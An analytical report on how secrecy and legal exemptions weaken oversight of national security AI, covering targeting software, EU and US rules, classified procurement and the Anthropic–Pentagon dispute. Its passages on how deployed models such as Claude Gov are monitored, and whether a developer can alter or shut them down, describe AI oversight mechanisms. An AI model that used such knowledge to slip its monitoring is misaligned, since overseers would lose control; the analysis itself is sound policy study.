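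Sullivan's argument about costs is strongest for civilians in war zones. Under the law of war, an attack on a lawful target may kill some civilians if their deaths are not excessive in relation to the military advantage. Lawyers assess this strike by strike. Software that finds many more lawful targets, as Israel's reportedly did in Gaza, allows many more strikes in which some civilian deaths are lawful. Total civilian deaths can therefore rise steeply even if no one breaks the law and the software makes no mistakes.

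A Ukrainian programme lets foreign defence companies test products at the front. Its director says the companies get feedback almost immediately and do not have to wait months for testing permits. Sullivan observes that Ukrainian soldiers and civilians suffer the consequences of any failures.

In war, equipment faults that lose battles bring harsher consequences than any regulator imposes. A drone that attacks its own side or misses enemy tanks gets its users killed, so rivalry rewards reliability as well as speed. This pressure is probably much weaker for faults that kill civilians on the other side, which may have few consequences for the operator, especially if nobody finds out about them.

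Rivalry also doesn't force a country to lower its safety standards. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, give the example of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the first atomic bombs. During the arms race with the Soviet Union, Starr developed methods for deciding how much risk from a technology the public should accept. He proposed a limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now cite an arms race with China to avoid comparable limits, and that unreliable systems would weaken American defences rather than strengthen them. The example shows that competition and strict standards can coexist, though it somewhat favours their argument, because people living near an American power station are American voters, unlike those near a foreign target.

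Moving fast may also bring less advantage than the race metaphor suggests. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, points out that armies needed major institutional changes before gunpowder and aircraft transformed warfare. If AI is similar, the first army to buy it may not be the first to use it well, and a few months of review would sacrifice little advantage.

A better argument for keeping reviewers away from some secret work is that early review might discourage ideas that look foolish at first. *Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024) notes that small, secretive teams in national security agencies conceived satellites, lithium-iodine batteries and the internet, but it leaves open whether such teams succeed because of secrecy or in spite of it. Even if secrecy does help inventors, that is a reason to leave laboratories alone, and it gives little reason to exempt a tool that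 thousands of soldiers already use.

### The double black box

Classification hides national security decisions from the public, and even the users and programmers of many AI models can't follow how a model reached its output. Deeks calls this combination a "double black box". Someone with a clearance can see the classified information and still not understand how the model works.

Patel's review describes how this hampers particular overseers. Government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind an algorithm, especially if a contractor trained it. Members of Congress may not know why an AI-powered weapon failed or whether intelligence officials used AI to write a report, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. They may not be keen to find out, because both parties agree that the United States needs AI to compete with China. In the calculation above, an opaque model would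 lower the chance of finding a fault. Halving that chance to 0.05 would cut the expected credit for inspecting the secret programme from 20 to 10.

The opacity of AI systems is easy to exaggerate. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), which uses the military as its case study, argues that critics treat very different systems as one thing, although each has its own limitations. A route planner that follows written rules is much easier to check than a large language model. People are also opaque, since nobody can inspect an intelligence analyst's brain and analysts' explanations of their own reasoning are not always reliable. A reviewer can at least rerun a model on the same data, change one input and count the errors. Outsiders could know from such tests that Maven once recognised tanks less reliably than people did.

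Counting errors requires knowing the right answers. Sullivan argues that armed forces often don't know them, because battlefield reports are incomplete and officers have reasons to record a strike as a success. Yet military researchers attributed about half of the civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification. Investigators can evidently establish the truth in some cases, and people made many of these mistakes without AI. An opaque model is therefore a serious obstacle to oversight mainly when nobody checks afterward what it got wrong.

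Patel accepts most of Deeks's diagnosis but doubts some of the remedies. Deeks proposes that the executive notify Congress of high-risk uses of AI, as it does for covert action. Patel objects that notification suits separate, identifiable actions, whereas AI that supports battlefield command may run continuously. A notice about each of Maven's recommendations would overwhelm a committee. Notices about major new versions might be useful, but only to staff who could interpret the test results.

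Patel also doubts that technology companies will restrain the government, since many are pressing it to buy more AI and warning against regulation. Anthropic, however, restricted how the Department of Defense could use its Claude models, and on 27 February 2026 the Department labelled the company a national security risk. According to Sullivan, US forces reportedly used Claude to begin operations in Iran less than 24 hours later. These later events complicate Patel's prediction, because a company was willing to act as a check, but the government could punish it and apparently kept using the model.

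### Goldsmith's reply

Goldsmith (2012) argues in *Power and Constraint* that secrecy and war do not free a president from scrutiny. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, had seen the secret programmes from inside as a senior Justice Department lawyer under President George W. Bush. After September 2001, presidents claimed sweeping powers over detention, military trials and surveillance. He says congressional committees, government lawyers, courts and the press then imposed thousands of legal and political constraints on them, most of them barely visible. In his view, the presidency became more accountable than ever before, as well as more powerful.

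Goldsmith calls this system the "presidential synopticon". In a synopticon, many people watch one person. Kirkus Reviews lists lawyers, inspectors general and human rights activists among the watchers, and notes that the internet helped them.

This is a strong answer to the argument that oversight is weak because the work is secret and wins no votes. Some overseers have clearances, so classification does not keep them out. Government lawyers, inspectors general and judges review secret work because it is their job, so they do not need voters to reward them for it. They can also alert others. Inspectors general reported on the CIA's detention and interrogation of prisoners and on Bush's secret surveillance programme, and in 2006 the Supreme Court struck down Bush's military commissions.

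Oversight may even have helped the executive. According to the Federalist Society's review of *Power and Constraint*, Goldsmith thinks the pushback produced a consensus about which tools a president could use against terrorism, and that this is why President Obama kept so many of Bush's. Anderson similarly argues that a president who consults Congress before a controversial CIA operation can share the blame if it fails. An administration that thought this way would want more review of its riskiest AI.

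*An Insufficiently Accountable Presidency* replies that Goldsmith sets too low a bar for accountability, noting that senior officials went unpunished for torture and extraordinary rendition (the secret transfer of detainees to other countries). The objection is fair, but it concerns punishment for past abuses more than the power to stop current ones. Goldsmith's examples may also transfer poorly to AI. Detainees at Guantánamo Bay were identified and eventually had lawyers who could take their cases to court, whereas people on a target list usually don't know they are on it.

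### The checks that still work in 2026

Goldsmith no longer describes the system this way. In May 2026, according to Dartmouth's *Former White House Lawyers Warn About Executive Abuses* (2026), he said that Congress was "basically out of commission", that the internal checks on the presidency "have all been eliminated", and that the courts were almost alone in standing up to the president.

Government lawyers were central to the 2012 argument. Executive Functions' *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch* explains that their advice is especially important because most executive action never comes before a judge, but that the president's own reading of the law binds them. Executive Functions' *Trump's Impact on Executive Power, Eleven Months In* says President Trump has used strict loyalty tests and quick dismissals to impose his reading more thoroughly than any predecessor. The Brennan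 Center's *The Department of Justice's Broken Accountability System* (2025) reports that the administration has also dismantled the internal controls that held Justice Department lawyers to professional standards. Lawyers can still advise against an unlawful use of AI, but doing so has become riskier.

"All" is probably too strong for the internal checks. Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0* concludes that the president has brought inspectors general largely, but not entirely, under his control. Outside the executive branch, *Trump's Attack* portrays the Republican majority in Congress as the president's pliable partner in the first months of his second term.

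The courts are the strongest remaining check in general, but one of the weakest on classified AI. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) reports Deeks's point that courts have to wait for someone to bring a case, and then tend to defer to the executive. *Trump's Attack* describes the lower courts as speed bumps and says the Supreme Court did little to slow most of the president's policies. Goldsmith adds that the administration can gain from an illegal act even when it loses in court, because the act has already frightened its opponents. A ruling against an unlawful strike would likewise come after people had died.

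In 2025, Patel proposed publishing summaries of the inventories of high-impact national security AI that President Biden's October 2024 memorandum required agencies to compile. President Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026, so some of the disclosure Patel hoped for no longer has a legal basis.

Reporters still raise alarms, as the coverage of Maven and of the school strike in Minab shows, but they can't compel an answer.

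## National security exemptions in AI law

The main AI rules in Europe and the United States mostly exempt national security uses. Secrecy would weaken oversight less if the law still required outside review of secret AI systems.

Lawmakers can exempt national security uses of AI in at least three ways. Suppose an army field hospital wants to use an AI triage tool. Under a full exclusion, the general AI law does not apply to the tool and nothing replaces it. Under a parallel regime, the hospital follows separate rules for military AI, which the president or the armed forces usually write. Under a case-by-case waiver, the general law applies, but an official may excuse the hospital from one of its duties, such as testing the tool in advance, after giving a reason.

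| Kind of exemption | Example | Rules that still apply | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exclusion | EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | Other laws, such as those on human rights | None under the Act |
| Parallel regime | The US framework of October 2024 | Separate rules for national security systems | An internal inventory |
| Waiver | A US civilian agency excuses one system from a required test | Every duty the official has not waived | A written reason and a report to OMB |

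A waiver is the easiest of these exemptions to oversee, since someone has to sign it and others can ask that person why. A parallel regime can be as strict as the general law or impose almost no requirements, depending on who writes it.

### The EU AI Act

When the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, most regulators were still issuing ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, according to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The Act is binding and sorts AI by risk.

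The top tier consists of banned practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour and, with some exceptions, live face recognition by police in public places. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the bans to AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The next tier, high-risk AI, covers safety components of products such as medical devices, along with listed uses in areas such as policing, recruitment and border control. Providers of these systems must manage risks, document how their systems work and show that they are accurate and robust. Below that, the main requirement for chatbots and deepfake generators is disclosure that AI is involved, and there are almost no requirements for spam filters. General-purpose models have separate rules.

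Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as someone sells or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (quoted from *Article 2*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text). The exclusion applies whether the seller or user is a ministry or a company.

The exclusion covers every risk tier in the AI Act, including the banned uses. An intelligence agency that scored citizens on their social behaviour to find threats to the state would not breach the Act, though it might well breach other laws. The exclusion also applies regardless of the stakes, so a tool that ranks targets is outside the Act, and software that only assigns soldiers to barracks probably is too.

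The article excludes systems sold or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, "with or without modification", and does not mention design. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety at work, summarises the exclusion as covering systems "designed exclusively" for those purposes, which would leave an army's use of a commercial chatbot inside the Act. The last sentence of Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, is clearer than the article. It places a system sold for civilian or police work outside the Act when someone uses it for military or national security purposes (reproduced by the data protection consultancy DATUREX). Recitals are not binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

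The word "exclusively" therefore constrains sellers more than armies. A company that offers the same face-recognition product to spies and police has to meet the Act's requirements for it. The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou expects such companies to need at least two versions, one that complies with the Act and one that doesn't (*The AI Act National Security Exception*, Verfassungsblog, 2024). They could also sell everyone the compliant version, which would extend some of the Act's protection to excluded users even though the law doesn't require it.

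### Earlier EU case law

Before the AI Act, the EU's Court of Justice had taken a narrower view of the national security exception. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about national laws that made telecoms companies retain customer data, it held that the exception covers only what the state does itself. EU law applies when a government imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law regulates, even if the government's aim is national security.

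The exception in Article 2(3) applies regardless of the type of entity involved. Vogiatzoglou argues that this may contradict the Court's case law, which ranks above the Act. In 2021, member states proposed an almost identical exception for a new privacy regulation.

The conflict may be smaller than it looks. The Court was deciding the scope of an existing privacy directive. It did not hold that EU legislators must regulate everything the treaties allow, so they may have been free to leave private suppliers of security AI out of a new law. The Court could also narrow Article 2(3) without striking it down, because it has long interpreted security exceptions strictly. Until it rules, the European Commission and national authorities have to enforce the limits of the exemption, and Vogiatzoglou expects countries to differ.

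They also have to separate national security, which the Act excludes, from public security, which it covers. The Court defines national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society from activities that could seriously destabilise the country, such as terrorism. EU law describes public security in much the same terms, as protection from serious threats to institutions, essential services and the survival of the population. The Court distinguishes the two by how serious and specific the threat is. The general risk of serious crime concerns public security, while a foreseeable terrorist plot may concern national security. Vogiatzoglou points out that a company selling an AI system can't know in advance which kind of threat its customer will use it against.

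Because the national security exclusion is vague, governments can interpret it broadly. Civil society groups such as the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law fear that states will invoke it for border control. Vogiatzoglou cites the scandal over Pegasus, spyware that infects phones, as a precedent for governments invoking national security to escape EU oversight.

Other EU law still covers some of the AI systems exempted for national security. If an intelligence service's AI uses personal data that an internet provider or a police force first collected, EU data protection law and the Charter of Fundamental Rights still apply. In Vogiatzoglou's interpretation, an AI system falls outside data protection law only if it processes no personal data or only data about people outside the EU. A tool that ranks targets abroad may process only data about people outside the EU, so one of the highest-stakes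 uses may have the least protection.

### A borrowed face-recognition system

Suppose an intelligence service in an EU country buys a face-recognition system to find foreign spies. The vendor built it for the service and sells it to nobody else. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes both the sale and the use, so the Act does not require the vendor to document the system or have anyone assess it.

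A year later the service lends the system to the police, who want to identify a burglar from a security camera recording. This is law enforcement, so the Act now applies. Under Recital 24, whoever uses the system for the new purpose is responsible for bringing it into compliance, even if the loan is temporary. Once the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, the police will need technical documentation and test results that the vendor may never have produced. If they search recordings for a particular suspect, they will also have to ask a judge or similar authority for approval, within 48 hours at the latest.

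If the police instead connected the system to live cameras in a public square, the ban on live face recognition would already apply. Its exceptions cover serious cases, such as searching for an abducted child or preventing a terrorist attack, but not burglary.

Without any loan, the police could send the photograph to the intelligence service, which would run the search and send back a name. Legally this would change nothing, because the Act's exemption depends on the purpose of a use, not on which agency carries it out, and identifying a burglar is not a national security purpose. But the only record of the search would be inside the intelligence service, where a regulator might have no right to look for it.

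Terrorism cases are harder. If the police are looking for someone who plans to bomb a railway station, they can plausibly argue that their purpose is national security, which would take even a police search outside the Act. The Court's mention of terrorism in its definition supports this argument. But EU law also treats terrorism as a crime for the police to investigate, and a court would have to decide whether the purpose was "exclusively" national security.

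The law is fairly clear about the search for the burglar and unclear about the search for the bomber, but enforcement in both cases depends on somebody learning about the search. Even when the Act applies, the police have lighter duties than other users. They can sometimes start using a system before its assessment is complete, and they enter their systems in a part of the EU register that the public can't read. Legislators could have given intelligence services similar concessions instead of excluding them from the Act.

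### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has drafted the first binding international treaty on AI and human rights. Article 3 lets countries exclude activities that protect their national security interests, though it refers to their obligations under international law.

The treaty does not yet bind anyone. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Israel and Ukraine, but only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it. According to the Council of Europe, at least three of the five must be its own member states, and the EU is not one. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through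 the AI Act, which already excludes national security.

Vogiatzoglou finds the AI convention's national security exclusion hard to justify because the older European Convention on Human Rights has none. Under the older convention, a government may limit rights such as privacy for national security, but it has to show a court that the limit is necessary. In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body had authorised it.

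Review by the European Court of Human Rights is a good model for oversight under secrecy, since an intelligence agency remains answerable to judges whom its government can't dismiss. But it protects people under surveillance in Europe much better than people whom European forces bomb abroad, because the court has generally been reluctant to apply the European Convention on Human Rights to air strikes outside territory the attacking state controls.

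### The US framework of 2024

From October 2024 to June 2026, the United States had separate rules for AI in national security systems. A framework that accompanied President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) set out these rules. According to the White House, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), now memo M-25-21, covered every other federal use of AI.

The American boundary depends on the information system, whereas the European one depends on the purpose of each use. If an American intelligence agency had lent its face-recognition system to the FBI for a burglary case, the applicable set of rules would have depended on whether the system still counted as a national security system while the FBI was using it, but one of the two sets would have applied either way. The legal definition of a national security system also leaves out most routine administrative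 software, such as payroll, so in that respect it is narrower than the European exclusion.

The framework began with banned uses. Several bans mostly repeated existing law, such as one on using AI to "unlawfully" burden free speech, but others added new restrictions. Agencies could not let AI make the final decision on an asylum claim. They could not use it to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested it rigorously and trained staff were responsible for the estimate. They also had to keep a human involved in actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

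The framework's next category was high-impact uses. It used the same "principal basis" test as OMB, but applied it to decisions that could create significant risks to safety, human rights or national security, among other things. It presumed some uses were high-impact, such as live biometric tracking for military action, classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, and handling nuclear or biological materials that someone might unintentionally turn into weapons. It left autonomous weapons to the Department of Defense's directive.

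The framework's own list of high-impact uses did not mention recommending targets for air strikes. The framework also borrowed OMB's civilian list, but only for activities that took place inside the United States, affected US persons or bore on immigration. A tool like Maven that ranked buildings abroad would therefore have counted as high-impact only if it met the general definition. The Department could have argued that it didn't, because an officer's judgement was the principal basis for each strike. Civilian agencies have made a similar argument about their own tools.

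For uses that qualified, agencies had to follow minimum practices much like OMB's civilian safeguards. They could not use the AI if its benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks. They also had to guard against operators relying on it too much and give staff a way to report misuse.

An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these requirements for up to a year at a time, for example if following one would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to report each waiver to the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days. Departments had to publish how many waivers they granted, and each agency had to give the adviser an annual inventory of its high-impact uses.

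Nearly all compliance with the framework was handled internally, as in civilian agencies, and the inventory stayed within the executive branch. Only federal employees had a way to dispute a decision that AI had informed. Still, the framework produced records, and a congressional committee could have requested the inventory by name.

### NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026, President Trump replaced NSM-25 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which keeps several of the old principles. Agencies must still test their AI, obey the Constitution and privacy law, and hold commanders and agency heads responsible for how people use it. The memorandum also requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

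Its own short list of prohibitions bars national security agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance. The bias clause has a precedent in a July 2025 executive order, which the White House describes as keeping ideologically biased models out of the federal government. The surveillance clause adds no new restriction, since it covers only surveillance that is already prohibited.

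NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which removes the 2024 framework's list of banned uses, high-impact category, minimum practices, inventory and published waiver counts. The framework also named the laws of war and human rights law among the obligations agencies had to respect. NSPM-11 refers only to applicable laws in general, and its civil liberties section mentions only American protections and citizens. These changes do not make the formerly banned uses lawful. The laws of war still bind the United States, and nuclear command has its own rules.

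Most of the detail is left to later documents. OMB's director and the Committee on National Security Systems had to issue a policy within 90 days on governing AI in these systems, including what agencies must report. The policy had to match civilian rules such as M-25-21 as closely as possible, "to the extent appropriate". A classified annex and an update to the autonomous weapons directive were also due within 90 days. Documents on risk management and testing methods were due after 120 days.

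OMB's role in this is an improvement in one respect, because OMB is outside the defence and intelligence agencies, although it answers to the same president. The Committee, by contrast, mainly deals with cybersecurity. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*, reports that the president re-established the Committee about a week after signing NSPM-11. The memorandum that re-established it, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), sets out cybersecurity rules and the role of the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). Such a committee may be good at keeping an enemy from tampering with a targeting tool but less used to asking whether the tool selects the wrong buildings.

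The policy and the annex were due on 3 September 2026. There seems to be no public report that the government issued either one, or that it missed the deadline. This is weak evidence of a missed deadline, particularly for the annex, which may have been issued in secret. NSM-25 also had a classified annex, but it came with a public framework. The new policy is very unlikely to have taken effect the day NSPM-11 was signed. If it didn't, national security AI was for a time subject only to the agencies' own rules and general law, with no government-wide list of minimum safeguards.

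Commentators disagree about how much has changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. EPIC says the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* is more favourable. In it, Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under President Biden, finds "more continuity than change" on actual policy, because both presidents made human commanders accountable. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements.

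Horowitz is right about the principle, but the mechanisms have changed a great deal. The 2024 framework held commanders accountable for following a list of specific steps, and an auditor could check whether each had happened. NSPM-11 makes them accountable for obeying the law and making sure the AI is reliable, which is harder to check. Horowitz's reading will look better if the missing policy restores something like the old list. He doubts whether anyone trusts this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI, and both he and Nguyen want Congress involved. Nguyen wants it to write the main safeguards into law, which would prevent a president from removing them unilaterally.

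### The case for exemptions

The EU's simplest defence of its exclusion is that it had no choice. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, so a law regulating how intelligence services use AI might exceed the EU's powers. Critics reply that, after *La Quadrature du Net*, the treaty protects the state's own activities but not the companies that supply it. A defender can answer that member states might have refused to pass the Act without a broad exclusion, and that a law covering hospitals, employers and police was worth having even with one. This political argument may well be true, but it doesn't show that the treaty required the exclusion. The treaty also leaves each member state free to pass its own law on military AI, and it has no bearing on the United States, where Congress can legislate for the armed forces.

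Operational secrecy is a stronger argument for exemptions in both the United States and Europe. A public register entry could reveal to an enemy what a targeting tool can recognise, and a right of appeal could alert a suspect to surveillance. Critics answer that an agency can assess and record its AI without publishing anything, as the 2024 framework required and as European police will do in the closed part of the EU register. Supporters of exemptions can reply that a central list of an army's most sensitive systems would be a valuable target for foreign spies, and that each additional reader adds risk. That risk is a good reason to limit who holds the list and how much it contains, but a much weaker reason to drop the duty to test a system, since the agency can keep the test results internal.

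Recital 24, as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, argues that public international law is a more appropriate framework for military AI. Product safety rules do fit weapons badly, since a missile is meant to harm the people it hits. Under the laws of war, the test is whether the target was lawful and whether the harm to civilians was excessive. The critics' best reply is that those laws contain few specific requirements for testing software or keeping its logs, and without logs it is difficult to find out whether a strike was lawful. The duty to take precautions in attack may already imply adequate testing, but it leaves armies to decide what is adequate. The recital's argument also doesn't fit peacetime surveillance, which the laws of war hardly cover. For intelligence work, the recital relies instead on national rules, which vary by country.

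The last argument for exemptions is speed. NSPM-11 says that earlier administrations slowed AI adoption with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors deployed military AI with little regard for human oversight. An army that spends six months on an impact assessment may lose soldiers to an enemy that doesn't. Nguyen replies that agencies should reject the choice between adopting AI quickly with few guardrails and not adopting it at all. Vogiatzoglou adds that the AI Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and security are very basic, and that excluding national security splits the market and creates legal uncertainty for developers. If so, an exemption could slow suppliers down.

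Waivers would also meet much of the need for speed. The 2024 framework already let an agency waive a safeguard that got in the way of critical operations. NSPM-11 allows similar exceptions to its contractor rules for up to a year if agency heads report them within 30 days. The administration evidently considers that reporting requirement manageable.

Supporters of broader exemptions can answer that an official who fears blame may refuse to sign a waiver even when soldiers urgently need the tool. Published waiver counts could have provided some evidence, because a count near zero in wartime would suggest either that the safeguards caused few delays or that officials were afraid to waive them. The requirement to publish the counts ended with the framework.

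## Buying and testing AI in classified programmes

Even when AI law exempts a system, an agency usually has to buy it, and the purchase gives outsiders a few chances to examine it or limit its use. Rival bidders can object, auditors can read the contract, testers can try the product, and the supplier can set conditions on its use. Classified and fast-track programmes offer fewer of these chances. In 2026, the Department of Defense also set out to remove suppliers' conditions on lawful uses.

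### From contract to classified network

Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, has the best-documented path into national security work because a lawsuit made much of it public. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes that path. Neither side disputed most of the facts, though many come from statements by Anthropic's staff.

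In an ordinary purchase, a contracting officer checks that the supplier has adequate finances and a decent record. To support classified projects, Anthropic also needed a Top Secret facility clearance, which the Department's security agency granted after 18 months of vetting. This vetting is much stricter, but it concerns a company's ability to keep secrets and has little to do with whether its model makes dangerous mistakes.

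Agencies normally buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which favours open competition and lets losing bidders protest to GAO. In July 2025 the Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), four leading AI companies received agreements with that ceiling, through a procedure mostly exempt from the Regulation.

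Each new version of Claude has to pass tests before the Department uses it. Department officials and outside cloud providers check the model's security and compare its answers with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, so they are independent of the developer but not of the customer. The public doesn't see the results. Civilian agencies must also test high-impact AI, but they publish some information about its risks.

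Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful activity on the commercial version of Claude and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has a safeguard that only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model already running on the Department's systems. The contract's usage policy still restricts what officials may do with Claude, but Anthropic would have to learn of a breach from someone else.

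| Step | Check in an open purchase | What replaces it on the classified route |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting the supplier | Review of its finances and record | The same concerns, plus a security clearance |
| Making the agreement | Published competition, with a right to protest | Often a negotiated agreement, with few grounds for protest |
| Testing the model | Agency tests, with some risk information made public | Unpublished tests by the Department and cloud providers |
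| Using the model | Vendor monitoring and a public inventory | Contract limits and the Department's own records |

Cleared auditors can still see some of this. For its study of how agencies buy AI, GAO read a classified list of more than 200 AI activities at the Department and chose four for close review, but it did not test whether the models work.

### Fast-track purchases and classified annexes

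The $200 million agreements were other transaction agreements, which Congress lets the Department use for research, prototypes and follow-on production. The two sides can negotiate most of the terms, including intellectual property rights, and the company may not need the special accounting systems that many government contracts require. This attracts firms that would otherwise avoid government work. GAO warns that such agreements may provide less accountability and transparency than ordinary contracts. It contrasts this with OMB's civilian guidance, under which buying high-impact AI may require more transparency than other purchases.

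Officials have good reasons to want to buy AI quickly. Senior staff at Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, by which time the technology is no longer innovative. Haste can reduce testing at civilian agencies too. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used an existing contract to get an AI tool for disaster planning on time, then found it could not require the vendor to test the tool further after the award.

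The middle tier of acquisition is a fast route for buying weapons. It lets the armed forces build a prototype or field a nearly finished design within about five years, without many of the reviews that a traditional major programme must pass.

Some rules and spending for secret programmes appear in classified annexes, which are secret supplements to public documents. Congress uses one each year to set out the details of intelligence spending, and members may read it but not discuss it in public. Someone who reads only the public document can't tell whether its annex tightens or loosens the rules. But an overseer who knows an annex exists can ask for it, which is harder when the whole rule is secret.

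### Contract terms as regulation

Anthropic's usage policy for the Department was looser than its commercial one. It allowed analysing foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Congress has not banned autonomous weapons, and the Department's own directive permits them after a review, so the contract was stricter than the law. The Department can rewrite its directive by itself, but it needed Anthropic's consent to change the contract.

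On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rejected such limits in an AI strategy that required officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every Department contract for AI services. The strategy also redefined Responsible AI, the Department's programme for making AI safe and trustworthy. According to GAO, the strategy calls for Responsible AI to use models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications.

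The strategy was a form of regulation by contract, since the Department used its buying power to set one rule for every supplier. Hegseth set that rule by memorandum, without a vote in Congress.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Department and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's platform for AI tools. The Department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

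On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports in the court record that Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. The Department later said that an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor had made it doubt whether the company would keep its software running. The record in the California case does not show what worried the executive, and Amodei told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

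Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, the Department would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Department and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence.

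Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memorandum in which Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, called Anthropic an unacceptable national security threat. On 4 March, Michael was still exchanging draft contract language with Amodei and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic went to two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws. One derives from a 2010 act and defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims under this law and the Constitution. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process.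 Michael had warned in a memorandum of possible backdoors, but nobody rebutted Anthropic's evidence that it could not access a deployed model. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. Only the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit can review exclusions under it, and in April that court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the Department obtains vital AI during a war.

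On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. As Bot Mutiny reports, the majority held that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic may not be able to reach a deployed model, but it shapes every new version through training, and the Department can't use an old version forever. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the words near "manipulate" in the law, such as "sabotage", imply deception, whereas Anthropic had openly enforced contract terms.

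On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands, although Judge Lin has set aside the designation under the older law.

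The majority's reasoning could apply to almost any AI supplier, since they all shape their models through training. During oral argument in May, Judge Neomi Rao described the technology as "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If an opaque model and a disagreement over terms are enough to justify exclusion, the Department could exclude any company that insists on a limit. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, calls the decision troubling and warns of uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

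### Who should set the limits

Voters can replace a president, and Congress can restrain the armed forces, but neither chose Amodei to decide how the military uses AI. A company might also change its limits when it needs money, and another might choose limits that most people would dislike. Hegseth told Anthropic that no vendor would hold "veto power" over the Department. Amodei accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

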